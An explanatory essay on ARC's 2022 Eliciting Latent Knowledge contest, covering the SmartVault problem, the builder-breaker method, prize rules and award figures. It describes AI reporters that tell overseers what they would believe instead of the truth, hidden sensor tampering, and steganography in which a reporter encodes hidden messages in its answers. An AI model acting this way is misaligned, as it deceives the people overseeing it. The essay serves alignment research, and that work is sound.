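# The 2022 Eliciting Latent Knowledge Prize as a Way to Recruit and Train Alignment Researchers

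## The problem ARC posed and the method it wanted people to learn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the Eliciting Latent Knowledge Prize, an AI alignment research contest, in January and February 2022. ARC paid for proposed solutions to one open problem, which it had described in a long report a few weeks earlier. It also hoped to find people to hire and to teach outsiders how it reasoned. Such a contest can recruit well but do little for the research, or the reverse, and judging which happened requires knowing what ARC asked entrants to do.

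AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, gives this definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, where he compares an aligned AI to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. An assistant who misjudges what the employer wants can still be aligned, because the definition concerns only what the assistant is trying to do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI would make the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, which put it among the worst risks on his list.

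Christiano left the AI company OpenAI in January 2021 to start the Alignment Research Center (ARC). By December, its only researchers were Christiano and Mark Xu, according to the center's *ARC is hiring!*. They worked with pen and paper, looking for ways to train AI that would stay safe no matter how large the systems grew or how they worked internally. Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote the December 2021 report with them.

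### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building's sensors, locks and traps are too numerous and complicated for a person to operate, so the AI runs them. Its core is a model called the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would record next. People rate samples of this predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would be rated highly.

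But people are rating footage, and a camera can show a safe diamond when the diamond is gone. In Scott Alexander's lay explanation, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The search could also find a plan in which the vault's own machinery swaps the diamond for a fake. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and Xu did not want to depend on them, because a capable enough planner might fool every camera at once. They also thought it needlessly dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

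Their alternative starts from what the predictor must contain. If it correctly forecasts an unchanging picture of a diamond because a thief is about to cover the lens, its calculations must include the covering of the lens. In that loose sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, although nothing on the screen shows it. This knowledge is latent, meaning that the model has it but people can't see it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer.

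### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in plain language. Trainers let a weak AI run the vault so that people can follow everything that happens. They adjust the reporter until its answers match people's answers, then hope it stays honest in cases too complicated for anyone to follow.

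This training could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator reports the predictor's knowledge of the room. A human simulator reports what a person looking at the same footage would believe. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thief comes, and the camera shows the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
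| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and clumsily covers the lens, so that any viewer notices | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a flawless fake picture | No | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

The training data can include only the first three rows, where the two reporters score identically. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors, therefore gets no signal from the data that favors honesty. It might still produce the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues thought this plausible, since the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, but they had no argument that it would happen. If a person mislabels even one example, the data favor the human simulator, which copies the mistake.

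The name "human simulator" can be slightly misleading. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter could learn many other ways of reasoning for itself that fit the training answers, and that imitating a person is only the easiest to picture.

### Two nets for one room

If some identifiable part of the predictor stands for the diamond, one could read the diamond's location directly from the predictor, without a reporter. ARC worried about predictors without such a part and used Bayes nets to reason about them. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that the probabilities for one variable depend on the value of another. One can observe some of the variables, such as the footage, but has to infer others, such as whether the thief has the diamond.

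In the report's scenario, the predictor has one such net and the humans have another. Here *z* stands for everything the predictor has inferred, *v* for the footage (including the part it predicts), *a* for the vault's actions, and *h* for the variables in the human net. The direct translator computes *h* = *f*(*z*), where *f* is a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones. The human simulator takes only *v* and *a* from the predictor and uses the human net to compute *P*(*h* | *v*, *a*), the probabilities a person would assign after seeing the footage and the actions.

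Sometimes the dictionary is easy to write. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". A program could check each point and look up which human category it falls under. In other cases the two nets divide up the world so differently that no short dictionary exists. This is called an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or model uses to represent the world. A predictor that tracked only atoms would have no variable for "person", and somebody would have to work out which arrangements of atoms count as a person.

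Christiano and colleagues considered such a clean mismatch of physics unlikely in practice. They were more concerned about messy mismatches, where the model's internal variables match no concept a human would recognize. They pointed to the large language models of the day, in which researchers could identify some internal structures but many others remained unidentified.

AI assistants could teach people the missing concepts by running experiments and explaining the results, extending the human net until it covered whatever the predictor had learned. ARC objected that explaining can take much more computation than predicting. It wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system, since developers under competitive pressure might otherwise not use it. ARC gave the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could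 also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train.

The mismatch also undermines a remedy that Alexander expected impatient readers to have thought of already, which is to prefer the simpler reporter. Trainers can do this with a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that penalizes an unwanted kind of model, here a complex one. When the predictor is small, the penalty should favor the translator, which needs only a dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking. But as the predictor's net grows and becomes more alien, the dictionary gets longer and the model of human thinking stays the same size, so past some point the penalty favors the human simulator.

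### Builder and breaker

That exchange, a proposal followed by a situation that defeats it, is a small example of ARC's research method. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how the humans think. The builder then states which honest reporter training ought to find in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that it could find instead. The builder can try to expose a contradiction in the scenario by asking for more detail, or try to show that training would find the honest reporter after all. If either attempt succeeds, the breaker needs a new scenario; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

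Under ARC's worst-case standard, a strategy is rejected if it would fail in even one plausible situation, even if nobody expects that situation to arise. This is why ARC could rely so heavily on Bayes nets while conceding that no real AI would consist of one. A predictor could conceivably reason that way about some things, and a strategy must still work when it does.

The breaker is restricted too, and must describe a concrete situation in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows it is wrong. ARC didn't formally define "knows" and relied instead on cases too clear to dispute. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a clear case. If a thief instead replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, it is unclear whether it is still the same diamond, so the breaker can't use that as a counterexample.

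ARC was this strict partly for safety, because a method that depends on people outwitting the AI may stop working soon after the AI overtakes them, with little warning and little time to invent another. The strictness also made research faster, since researchers could test a strategy on small invented cases and discard it in an afternoon if it failed any of them. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of progress within a year that would change the outlook at 25 percent. The three authors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made good progress toward either a solution or a clear account of why the problem is hard.

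### One round in full

Another round in the report is based on the order in which the predictor does its calculations. The predicted footage comes last because everything else feeds into it, making it the most "downstream" variable in the report's terms. A human simulator needs that footage to predict what a viewer would conclude from it, while a direct translator can use only the earlier calculations that establish what happened to the diamond.

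So the builder proposes to charge the reporter for how far downstream it reads. The trainers add up all the computation the predictor had to do to produce the values that the reporter uses, and count the total against it. This leaves a loophole, since a reporter could read only the predictor's raw inputs, at almost no charge, and redo all the work itself. The builder closes it by charging for the reporter's own computation too. Training now minimizes

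error on the questions + cost of the predictor's steps up to the values read + cost of the reporter's own steps.

In one example, a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips some time after the robber has left. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator has to wait, because a viewer's belief depends on whether the screen holds until the end of the footage. The penalty favors honesty in this example because the simulator needs extra steps.

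The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. When the camera is rigged, the predictor has not yet computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already certain that no viewer will believe it was. Now imagine a reporter that answers "the diamond is there" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay or that people will think it did. Because either condition is enough, this reporter never answers later than the honest one, and here it answers sooner and uses less computation. If the shortcut ever saves computation on the training data, training may settle on it, and the reporter will then say the diamond is there after it has been stolen.

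The breaker wins the round, although the reply doesn't show that the penalty would usually backfire. Christiano and colleagues still expected a practical best guess at ELK to combine many of the regularizers they had defeated on paper. But the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, includes the careful robber in a list of nine features of a hard case that new proposals had to handle or show to be impossible.

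### What a newcomer needed

Nobody in that round trained a model or ran an experiment, and the argument fits on a page. ARC saw this as an advantage over laboratory work because it could check many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one. A student with no computing budget could also make the same kind of argument as ARC's staff.

The reading list was short because ELK leaves aside much of what alignment theorists had been writing about for years, such as the complexity of human values, the nature of agency and the right theory of decisions. A newcomer could start from the report, which works through nine strategies and a reply to each, though its authors thought the last reply was far from watertight. *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, a later call for contest questions, named ELK as an example its organizers liked, citing its clear visuals and its approachability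 to people without a background in machine learning.

ARC encouraged beginners by inviting "dumb" questions, all of which it said it would try to answer, and by accepting job applications from people who had never done research. It also gave entrants a general way to find flaws in their own ideas, which was to imagine a model that chooses its answers purely to score well on whatever the training rewards.

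The problem was still not easy to start working on. The report has more than a hundred footnotes and long appendices, it is written for readers who already know what gradient descent and regularization are, and the contest announcement makes little sense without it. ARC had removed the need for a laboratory and years of background reading, but entrants still had to get through one long, dense document and then find the flaw in their own proposal before ARC did.

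## What the contest rules and award records show

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 to anyone who proposed a strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that ARC's known counterexamples did not defeat. ARC wrote in the announcement that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies and that many people could potentially help. It also thought that attempting the problem was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace", or understand its research more deeply. It said a major purpose of the contest was to support people until they understood ELK well enough to start contributing.

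### Hiring and teaching

ARC's announcement had nothing in it about jobs, but Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in a forum post urging people to enter that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires" for ARC. Karnofsky had reviewed a draft of the ELK report and questioned its authors about it, so he probably knew what they wanted. He also called himself "a bit desperate" to improve ARC's chances of hiring well, so he may have stressed the aim he cared about most. His remark is easier to believe because it did not help his case, since most of the post argued that people who would never work at ARC should enter anyway.

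The timing fits his account. ARC advertised for researchers on December 14, 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, and the contest opened within a month. ARC wanted to hire one or two people in early 2022, above all people "excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples" in its report. It suggested that a good applicant might already have ideas for solving ELK, even ones that didn't work. Applicants had a two-hour remote interview and then a full day on site, and ARC preferred to add a longer trial where possible. A contest entry let ARC see a stranger attempt the same kind of work before arranging an interview.

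Karnofsky also reported ARC's worry that potentially good hires were "selecting themselves out" because they overestimated how much experience they needed. He thought a general technical background was probably very important but a background in alignment was not. Much of what a good hire needed was the persistence to ask naive questions until the answers made sense.

People who doubt their research ability are hard to reach with a job advertisement, even one that says, as ARC's did, that applicants need no research background. They have to believe this and then present themselves as candidates, whereas they can try a puzzle without claiming to be researchers. If ARC then pays them $5,000, they have evidence against their doubts from the people who would be hiring them.

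Mostly, the same contest could serve both hiring and teaching, since ARC might employ someone who understands ELK well enough to contribute. But the two goals differ in what counts as success. With one or two vacancies, ARC could have met its hiring goal by finding a single good entrant, while teaching dozens of others would mostly benefit other employers or the field at large.

ARC gave another description in its tax filing for 2022, excerpted in Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center*, where it called the contest an international award for submissions that made novel progress on ELK. That description suits an ordinary research prize but fits the rules poorly, because ARC had told entrants that it would also pay for ideas that were not new.

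### What earned a prize

ARC published the first three tests below at the start and added the honorable mention later.

| Award | What the proposal had to do | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Top prize | Be new to ARC, and either seem promising enough or take a new idea to break | $50,000 |
| Intermediate prize | Be promising though ARC had already considered it, come with a new counterexample, clarify the problem, or be interesting in another way | Between $5,000 and $50,000 |
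| Basic prize | Handle every counterexample on ARC's list, so that the breaker would need a new one | $5,000 |
| Honorable mention | Be a good proposal, though a listed or readily available counterexample defeated it | $1,000 |

Contestants could win without solving ELK. A proposal could earn $5,000 even if ARC found a case where it failed, provided that ARC had to specify something new about the imagined situation to do so.

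ARC was willing to pay for ideas it had already considered, which is the clearest sign that it wanted more than research. An organization buying only new results would have no reason to do this. But an outsider who independently arrived at a strategy that Christiano and Xu had also thought worth examining had shown that they could do the work, which is useful to know when looking for colleagues. The policy also protected newcomers, who couldn't know what the two had tried in private.

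Entrants could win by showing why their own proposals failed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) let them describe a very broad, vague idea if they also presented a new counterexample showing why that whole category of solutions fails. Without a counterexample, they had to describe the strategy precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it, so that ARC didn't have to guess what a vague proposal meant before looking for its flaw.

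ARC told entrants it suspected that better training data alone could not solve ELK and that a solution would have to "open up the black box" by using a training objective that depends on the model's internal structure. It would hold proposals based only on the model's behavior to a higher standard. ARC wanted anyone proposing a regularizer to have in mind at least one concrete case, with all nine difficult features on its list, in which the regularizer favored the direct translator. It also advised entrants not to worry about predictors that had learned anything more complicated than straightforward inference.

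This guidance made the entries easier to compare and probably spared beginners a lot of aimless searching. It also narrowed the range of entries by pointing everyone toward areas ARC was already working on, which may partly explain why most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

### Help during the contest

Besides inviting "dumb" questions, ARC offered feedback on rough outlines, which was closer to tutoring. An entrant could email an outline, and ARC would try to reply with one of five verdicts. The best was "This qualifies" and the worst was "This definitely doesn't qualify". The other three were that the idea could qualify if it were clearer and dealt with a particular issue, that it was unlikely to be on track, and that ARC could not easily understand it.

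The feedback was one of the most useful parts of the design for teaching, because entrants could learn of a fault in time to fix it. But it makes the prizes harder to interpret as a measure of talent, since a winner might have found the whole strategy alone or might have needed two rounds of hints. An outsider can't tell which from the list of winners. An employer may not mind, since how someone responds to criticism is also worth knowing.

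The standard also rose during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could post the idea in the comments, with credit, along with a counterexample that every later submission also had to address. Someone who entered in February might therefore face a harder test than someone who entered in early January, though with more examples to learn from.

People could submit as many proposals as they liked, but ARC would not pay for each one separately. It promised each person at least what their best proposal would have earned alone, and warned that it might not pay much more. This left little reason to send the two judges many minor variations.

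ARC handled the deadline less well at first. It planned to judge entries until the end of January but reserved the right to stop sooner. One reader objected that this made them hesitant to start, because they would have to spread the work over a few weeks and the contest might end before they finished. An early closing would have hurt people with jobs or classes most, and they were among the people ARC hoped to reach. ARC eventually accepted entries until February 15.

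### Prizes for earlier ideas

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also awarded a total of $11,000 to four people for proposals they had made before the contest began. David Dalrymple received $5,000, Ramana Kumar $3,000, John Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had restated ideas from Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and one other person, and given one or two situations that ARC thought would break each. ARC then added the relevant counterexamples to the list that contest entries had to handle.

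These payments showed prospective entrants, before the contest had any winners, what a failed strategy looked like and that ARC would pay for one. They bought no new work, since ARC already had the ideas. Kumar and Maxwell later won prizes in the contest itself, Kumar as part of a team.

Dalrymple asked ARC to give a quarter of his award to Scott Viteri. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he had not read an earlier comment by Viteri. He calculated the quarter share using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint gain by averaging what each contributor adds across every order in which they could have joined.

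Here there are two orders. If Viteri's comment comes first, it produces nothing by itself, because Dalrymple is not yet there to have the idea. If Dalrymple comes first, he has half the eventual chance of success on his own, and the comment supplies the other half. Viteri's share is the average of the two:

(0 + ½) ÷ 2 = ¼

Dalrymple believed that ARC had passed along a quarter of the $5,000 ($1,250). Viteri also won $10,000 for his own proposal. This is a small episode, but it suggests that a list of prize-winners can leave out people whose comments made the winning ideas possible.

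### How many people won, and how much

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced results in two stages. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC reported that it had evaluated 30 distinct proposals that 25 people submitted before January 14, and had awarded $70,000. ARC wrote that the money went to eight people, but its list names only seven paid recipients, one of them twice. The eighth is probably Karnofsky, whose proposals would have earned another $15,000, but who was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

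The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, totaling $274,000. The 56 awards were equal to about 28 percent of the number of proposals, although a single award could cover more than one proposal by the same person. The 32 full prizes alone were equal to about 16 percent.

Excluding the $24,000 for honorable mentions, $250,000 remains for 32 prizes, a mean of about $7,800. The largest first-round prize was $20,000 and the minimum prize was $5,000, so at least half of the 32 prizes must have been below $10,000. The retroactive awards are probably not included in these sums, because three of the four were below the $5,000 minimum.

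This was a large but not extravagant expense for ARC. It was advertising full-time research salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, so the awards totaled about as much as one researcher in the middle of that range would earn in a year. They also equaled about 19 percent of the $1.43 million that ARC spent in 2022, based on Intellispect's copy of the filing.

The same filing lists $183,000 in grants to individuals in the United States and $74,000 in grants abroad. Much of this may well be prize money, but ARC did not label it that way in the filing, and the two figures total $17,000 less than the announced prizes. They therefore don't show exactly how much prize money ARC paid or where the winners lived.

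No proposal won $50,000. The 25 people who answered *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022) on the forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance at 31 percent, and the question resolved to "no" on March 9. Under ARC's rules, a proposal needed to be new to ARC and either promising enough or hard enough to break to win. In ARC's judgment, none of the 197 proposals met both conditions. That is mildly disappointing for the contest as research, though the top prize was a demanding target for two months' work by outsiders. The contest could still identify capable people without a $50,000 winner, since someone could show real skill with a proposal worth $5,000.

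ARC awarded less money per proposal after the first stage. It gave an average of about $2,300 per proposal for the first 30. If the final totals include that stage, as ARC's wording implies, the remaining 167 proposals received $204,000, or about $1,200 each on average. Perhaps the most prepared people entered early. The growing list of counterexamples would also have made later prizes harder to win, and ARC admitted that its standards shifted somewhat between the two halves of the contest. The published figures don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

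### A retreat for the winners

ARC continued to spend on the winners after the judging. Its tax filing lists the "contest & retreat" as a single program, which included a week of research and networking for prize-winners. A payout report from the grantmaker Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), records a grant for the event. The report lists the grant as $72,000 in its highlights and $54,543 in the longer write-up, without explaining the difference.

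Participants would run most of the retreat themselves and tell one another about their work, and professional alignment researchers would visit to present their own. Asya Bergal, who evaluated the grant, considered the case for it straightforward because the winners were "(presumably)" unusually likely to be able to contribute to alignment, and retreats had a strong record of getting people more involved.

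So only months after the contest ended, the fund was treating it as a way to identify talented people. This is good evidence of the contest's purpose, at least as a funder that knew the field saw it. It is weaker evidence that the contest did identify talented people, because Bergal wrote "presumably", meaning she assumed the winners were talented.

### Who entered, and how ARC judged

ARC did not report how many of the 197 proposals came from students, established researchers, or people who had never worked on alignment. It had announced the contest on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people already discussed alignment, so a complete outsider was less likely to hear of it. One award recipient commented that they had been on LessWrong for only about a month, which shows that the contest could reach newcomers, but judging whether it often did would require a count.

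ARC also did not publish the number of people who entered. The first 30 proposals came from 25 people, an average of 1.2 each. At that rate, the 197 proposals would have come from about 164 people, but this is a rough estimate. The actual number could be lower if some entrants tried again after getting feedback, or higher if some entered as teams.

The contest had at least 34 awardees, including Karnofsky and an entrant known only as "P". ARC's final post lists 32 of them. It omits Viteri and Holly Mandel, who were on the first-round list. ARC had chosen to present only the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 percent of submissions. The number of prizes was also 32, but this is a coincidence, because the 32 names appear in 29 listings, some of them for teams, and Karnofsky appears twice. ARC did not name the recipients of honorable mentions in that post, which makes it hard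 to trace what they did afterward.

The Alignment Research Center wrote that its judging involved "many fuzzy judgment calls" and "slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest", and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes. It apologized for these but did not plan to correct them because it lacked the time. It had warned entrants at the start that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion.

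A prize could depend on whether ARC counted a counterexample as new, which was sometimes difficult to decide. Several entrants proposed penalizing reporters that read too many of the predictor's internal values. ARC could defeat some of these proposals with a counterexample that had the same structure as one in its original report but was not technically the same. A proposal deserved at least $5,000 if that counterexample counted as new, and at most an honorable mention otherwise. ARC called the choice "a little bit ambiguous" and was relieved that most of the proposals had other components that required a more complex counterexample.

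ARC published no scores, and did not report whether Christiano and Xu judged entries separately or how often they disagreed. Without that information, nobody can estimate how many entrants near the cutoff would have had a different result if their entries had been judged again. Winning a prize is reasonable evidence that someone could follow ARC's method well enough to get past its known objections, perhaps with some help. Not winning is much weaker evidence that someone couldn't, and ARC cautioned that many interesting ideas had not met its conditions and that going without a prize "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal".

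## How ARC used published counterexamples to teach

Entrants could learn little from a prize or a rejection alone, because to improve an idea they needed to know which situation would break it. ARC published much of this information. It first released a list of nine features, then provided public answers, email verdicts and possible additions to the list during the contest. Afterward, *ELK prize results* sorted about 90 percent of the submissions by the counterexample that defeats them.

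### What the nine features ruled out

Someone who read the nine features carefully could reject several obvious ideas on their own. The first two features repeat ARC's case against a complexity penalty, and the next two extend it to computation time. A penalty on computation time also favors the human simulator if each human variable depends on a large share of an enormous predictor while reasoning in the human net stays easy.

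The predictor may have a short description even though it is enormous when it runs, just as a few physical laws can describe a vast simulation. This defeats a proposal in ARC's report to prefer reporters that make the predictor easier to compress. If the description is short enough, a dishonest reporter can memorize it and get full credit.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) based the tampering features in its contest list partly on its exchanges with outsiders. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, ARC had traced several outside proposals to the hopes that other sensors or experiments would reveal the tampering and that covert tampering would resemble tampering people can see. The contest list describes how each hope could fail. A successful attack may disconnect the cameras and controls from the world and attach them to a convincing simulation, so that no later experiment shows anything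 wrong. The steps toward undetectable tampering may also have nothing in common, as far as a person can tell, with the steps toward the detectable kind.

The list also pointed entrants to a gap worth exploring. ARC assumed that a person questioning the reporter could not think of questions that would force a human simulator to do hard reasoning. But in the contest announcement, ARC said it could not rule out that an entrant, designing the training from outside, would find a trick for generating such questions.

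### Questions in the comments

ARC told one reader that existing counterexamples already covered two of their rough ideas, and the reader posted the ideas so that others could see why. One idea was to reward the predictor for having internal workings that researchers find easy to interpret, which might prevent an ontology mismatch. Cotra and Xu objected that the best predictor might be incomprehensible, and that developers who insisted on a comprehensible one could lose to competitors who didn't.

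The reader then asked why this objection didn't rule out every proposal, since any method that pushes training away from a less demanding human simulator and toward a more demanding direct translator uses extra resources. The answer was that the predictor and the reporter have separate resource limits. If training the reporter takes about 10 percent of the resources needed to train the predictor, doubling that raises it only to 20 percent. Restricting how the predictor makes its predictions could require far more. So in practice entrants could make the reporter's training more demanding, within reason, but had to leave the predictor's training alone. ARC had said in its report that it wanted a method that used few resources, but this exchange made it much clearer which added demands counted.

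Another reader suggested training the reporter against a series of evaluators, numbered 1 to 100, with the first easy to fool and the last as good as a human. The trainers would punish the reporter whenever a stronger evaluator caught it deceiving a weaker one. The reader hoped the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone. ARC replied that it might instead learn to answer as evaluator 100 would, which would also earn a perfect score but would repeat every mistake evaluator 100 makes.

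The reader objected that the reporter never sees evaluator 100's labels, so it could hardly learn to imitate them. ARC's side suggested picturing training as drawing random programs from a barrel one at a time, throwing out any that make a mistake on the training data, and keeping the first that makes none. If that program happens to imitate evaluator 100, nothing in the training would reject it. Real training doesn't draw programs at random, but under the worst-case standard the builder has to show why it would avoid such a program.

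This is probably the most useful thing in the comments for a beginner, because it changes what they have to argue. They have to find something in the training that would rule out the dishonest alternative, rather than just say that a model would probably learn honesty.

Questions also helped ARC improve its report. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky recalled asking why a few very basic steps couldn't solve the problem. ARC had assumed that readers would see what was wrong with those steps, and revised the report to explain the flaw.

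Private feedback was less dependable. ARC sent an entrant called throwaway8238 brief comments on their experience with the problem but none on their analysis, and didn't answer a follow-up email. The entrant had reduced the vault to a few yes-or-no variables. A reader outside ARC told them publicly that this left a model with no structure to learn from, and so no way to extend what it learned in simple cases to complicated ones. The entrant eventually concluded that missing feedback was "a weak signal, if a signal at all", because ARC had hundreds of submissions to handle.

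ARC also held back some of its best teaching material. When it announced the first-round winners, it said it would release summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples after the February deadline. Dalrymple, commenting on the announcement, looked forward to seeing them published so that people could build on one another's ideas. Waiting probably discouraged copying, but people who entered in February couldn't see which proposals had won in January or why they fell short. This may have added to the duplication that later surprised ARC.

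### Rewarding answers that vary

One popular idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. When a safe diamond and a hidden theft look identical on camera, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different answers. The trainers could measure this variation by how hard the answers are to predict, or by how much they change when the predictor's internal state changes.

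The breaker describes a reporter whose answers vary arbitrarily. The reporter works out what a person would believe, including how unsure they would be, and then picks one of the possibilities at random. It uses the predictor's state as a random seed, which is a number that a program turns into random-looking choices.

Suppose a person who sees a flawless picture of the diamond would be 95 percent sure that it is there. The reporter then answers "no" in about 5 percent of such cases, but meaningless details of the predictor's state determine which ones, not whether a thief took the diamond. Its answers therefore vary with the predictor's state, as the reward requires. In the training cases, people are certain of the answer, so the reporter has only one possible answer to choose, and it matches the labels. If simulating a person is much easier than translating, it remains easier after adding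 this random choice.

The reward is flawed because it measures variation, which both honesty and noise produce. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind earned honorable mentions.

Another group of honorable mentions tried to recognize the human simulator by its contents. A simulator has to contain a model of human thinking, so one could train a second AI to predict human behavior from the reporter's internal workings, and penalize the reporter if the second AI does well. The breaker's counterexample is a simulator with scrambled workings, which gives the same answers but is useless for anything else. ARC's report also describes a penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. Two entries used a similar test to extend that penalty to any reporter that someone could easily convert into one that does, but scrambling defeats this as well.

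### Rewarding answers that help another AI

Random answers are useless, so the natural fix is to reward useful ones. Most prize-winning entrants proposed some version of this idea, which accounts for 16 of the 29 listings in ARC's final post. An auxiliary AI used the reporter's answers in some task, and the reporter scored well if the auxiliary AI did. Usually the task was to guess the predictor's internal values. In other versions, the auxiliary AI predicted future footage, or tried to tamper with the sensors or defend them.

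In their *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar proposed making the model predict from the reporter's output, so that all the information it uses has to pass through the reporter. They assumed that a direct translator would pass along everything that fits into human concepts. A human simulator would lose more information, so the predictions should get worse.

The breaker first replies that the reporter can use steganography, which means hiding information in answers that look ordinary to people. The reporter can do this with wording alone, since there are many ways to say that the diamond is safe and each could stand for something different. It can also hide information in how it answers questions that people can't check.

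A small calculation shows why the second trick pays. Suppose the auxiliary AI asks 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and could already guess each true answer correctly 90 percent of the time. An answer that is so predictable carries less than one bit of information, where a bit is what one learns from a fair coin toss:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Twenty honest answers therefore carry about 20 × 0.47 = 9.4 bits. If the reporter instead uses "yes" and "no" as code symbols, regardless of the truth, each answer can carry a full bit. The resulting 20 bits can distinguish about a million possible states of the predictor, compared with roughly 670 for the honest answers. The dishonest reporter is more useful to the auxiliary AI and so gets the higher reward, but a person learns nothing about the diamond from its answers.

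ARC thought that reporters could essentially always hide information in these ways, so the breaker could use them in a counterexample without making any special assumption. A proposal that failed because of such a counterexample received $1,000.

Many entrants anticipated that the reporter could hide a message to the auxiliary AI in its answers, and they changed their proposals to address this. Some restricted how the reporter could word its answers, for example by allowing only a few possible answers to each question. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another. Consistency makes cheating harder because the reporter can no longer change a single answer to change the message. It has to find a complete, believable story about the vault whose answers also encode the message, and the auxiliary AI has to work backward from that story. This might take more computation than answering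 truthfully.

The breaker now needs a world in which such stories take little computation to find. ARC's simplest example was a set of questions about the far side of the moon, where the reporter can invent anything without contradicting what it says about the vault. Trainers can avoid that by asking only relevant questions. But where tampering is possible, the footage always leaves many details unsettled, including whether tampering happened. The reporter can also use those details to carry its message. ARC wasn't sure that this would always be feasible, so it treated the breaker's reply as a substantial new assumption and paid at least $5,000 for proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

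So an entrant won a prize rather than an honorable mention by finding the first objection to their own proposal and dealing with it. ARC was paying people to act as their own breakers for one round, which is close to what it wanted from a colleague. One group of entrants later suggested penalizing the total information in the reporter's answers, which in the example above would favor the 9.4-bit truthful answers over the 20-bit code. They added that the penalty would not stop the harder kind of steganography, and so correctly judged where their idea fell on ARC's scale.

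### Requiring answers to change smoothly

Another prize-winning idea uses a series of nearly identical robberies. In each, a thief blocks the camera's view by raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery, half a second in the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the footage, so a viewer can't see it being raised.

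The ninth and tenth robberies differ by only about two thousandths of a second, and a direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both. A human simulator's answer switches from the diamond being gone in the first nine to it being safe in the tenth. One could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes a little.

It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. The reporter has access only to the predictor's representation of the world, so the obvious measure is how close two of the predictor's internal states are. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and inserting the word "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the text even though it describes a very different situation. With a predictor like this, the direct translator has to give very different answers for neighboring states, so the penalty may well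 favor the human simulator.

ARC then tried to rescue the proposal by suggesting that the predictor could be trained to use a smoother representation, for example by requiring that small changes in its internal state produce only small changes in what happens next. But the world isn't always smooth. A slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where the ball ends up a few seconds later. ARC reported that it had not found a definition of smoothness that avoids these problems, or seen one from anyone else.

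Sam Marks, the only winner listed under this idea, received the largest first-round prize, $20,000, which is consistent with ARC paying more for ideas it hadn't seen many times before. The example also teaches well because ARC took the builder's side after winning as the breaker, and readers could follow the repair until it failed.

### The other prize families

ARC's post explained the remaining prize families in the same way. Each gives a reason why honesty might be easier, and the breaker finds an even easier, dishonest way to pass the same test.

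| Strategy | Hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
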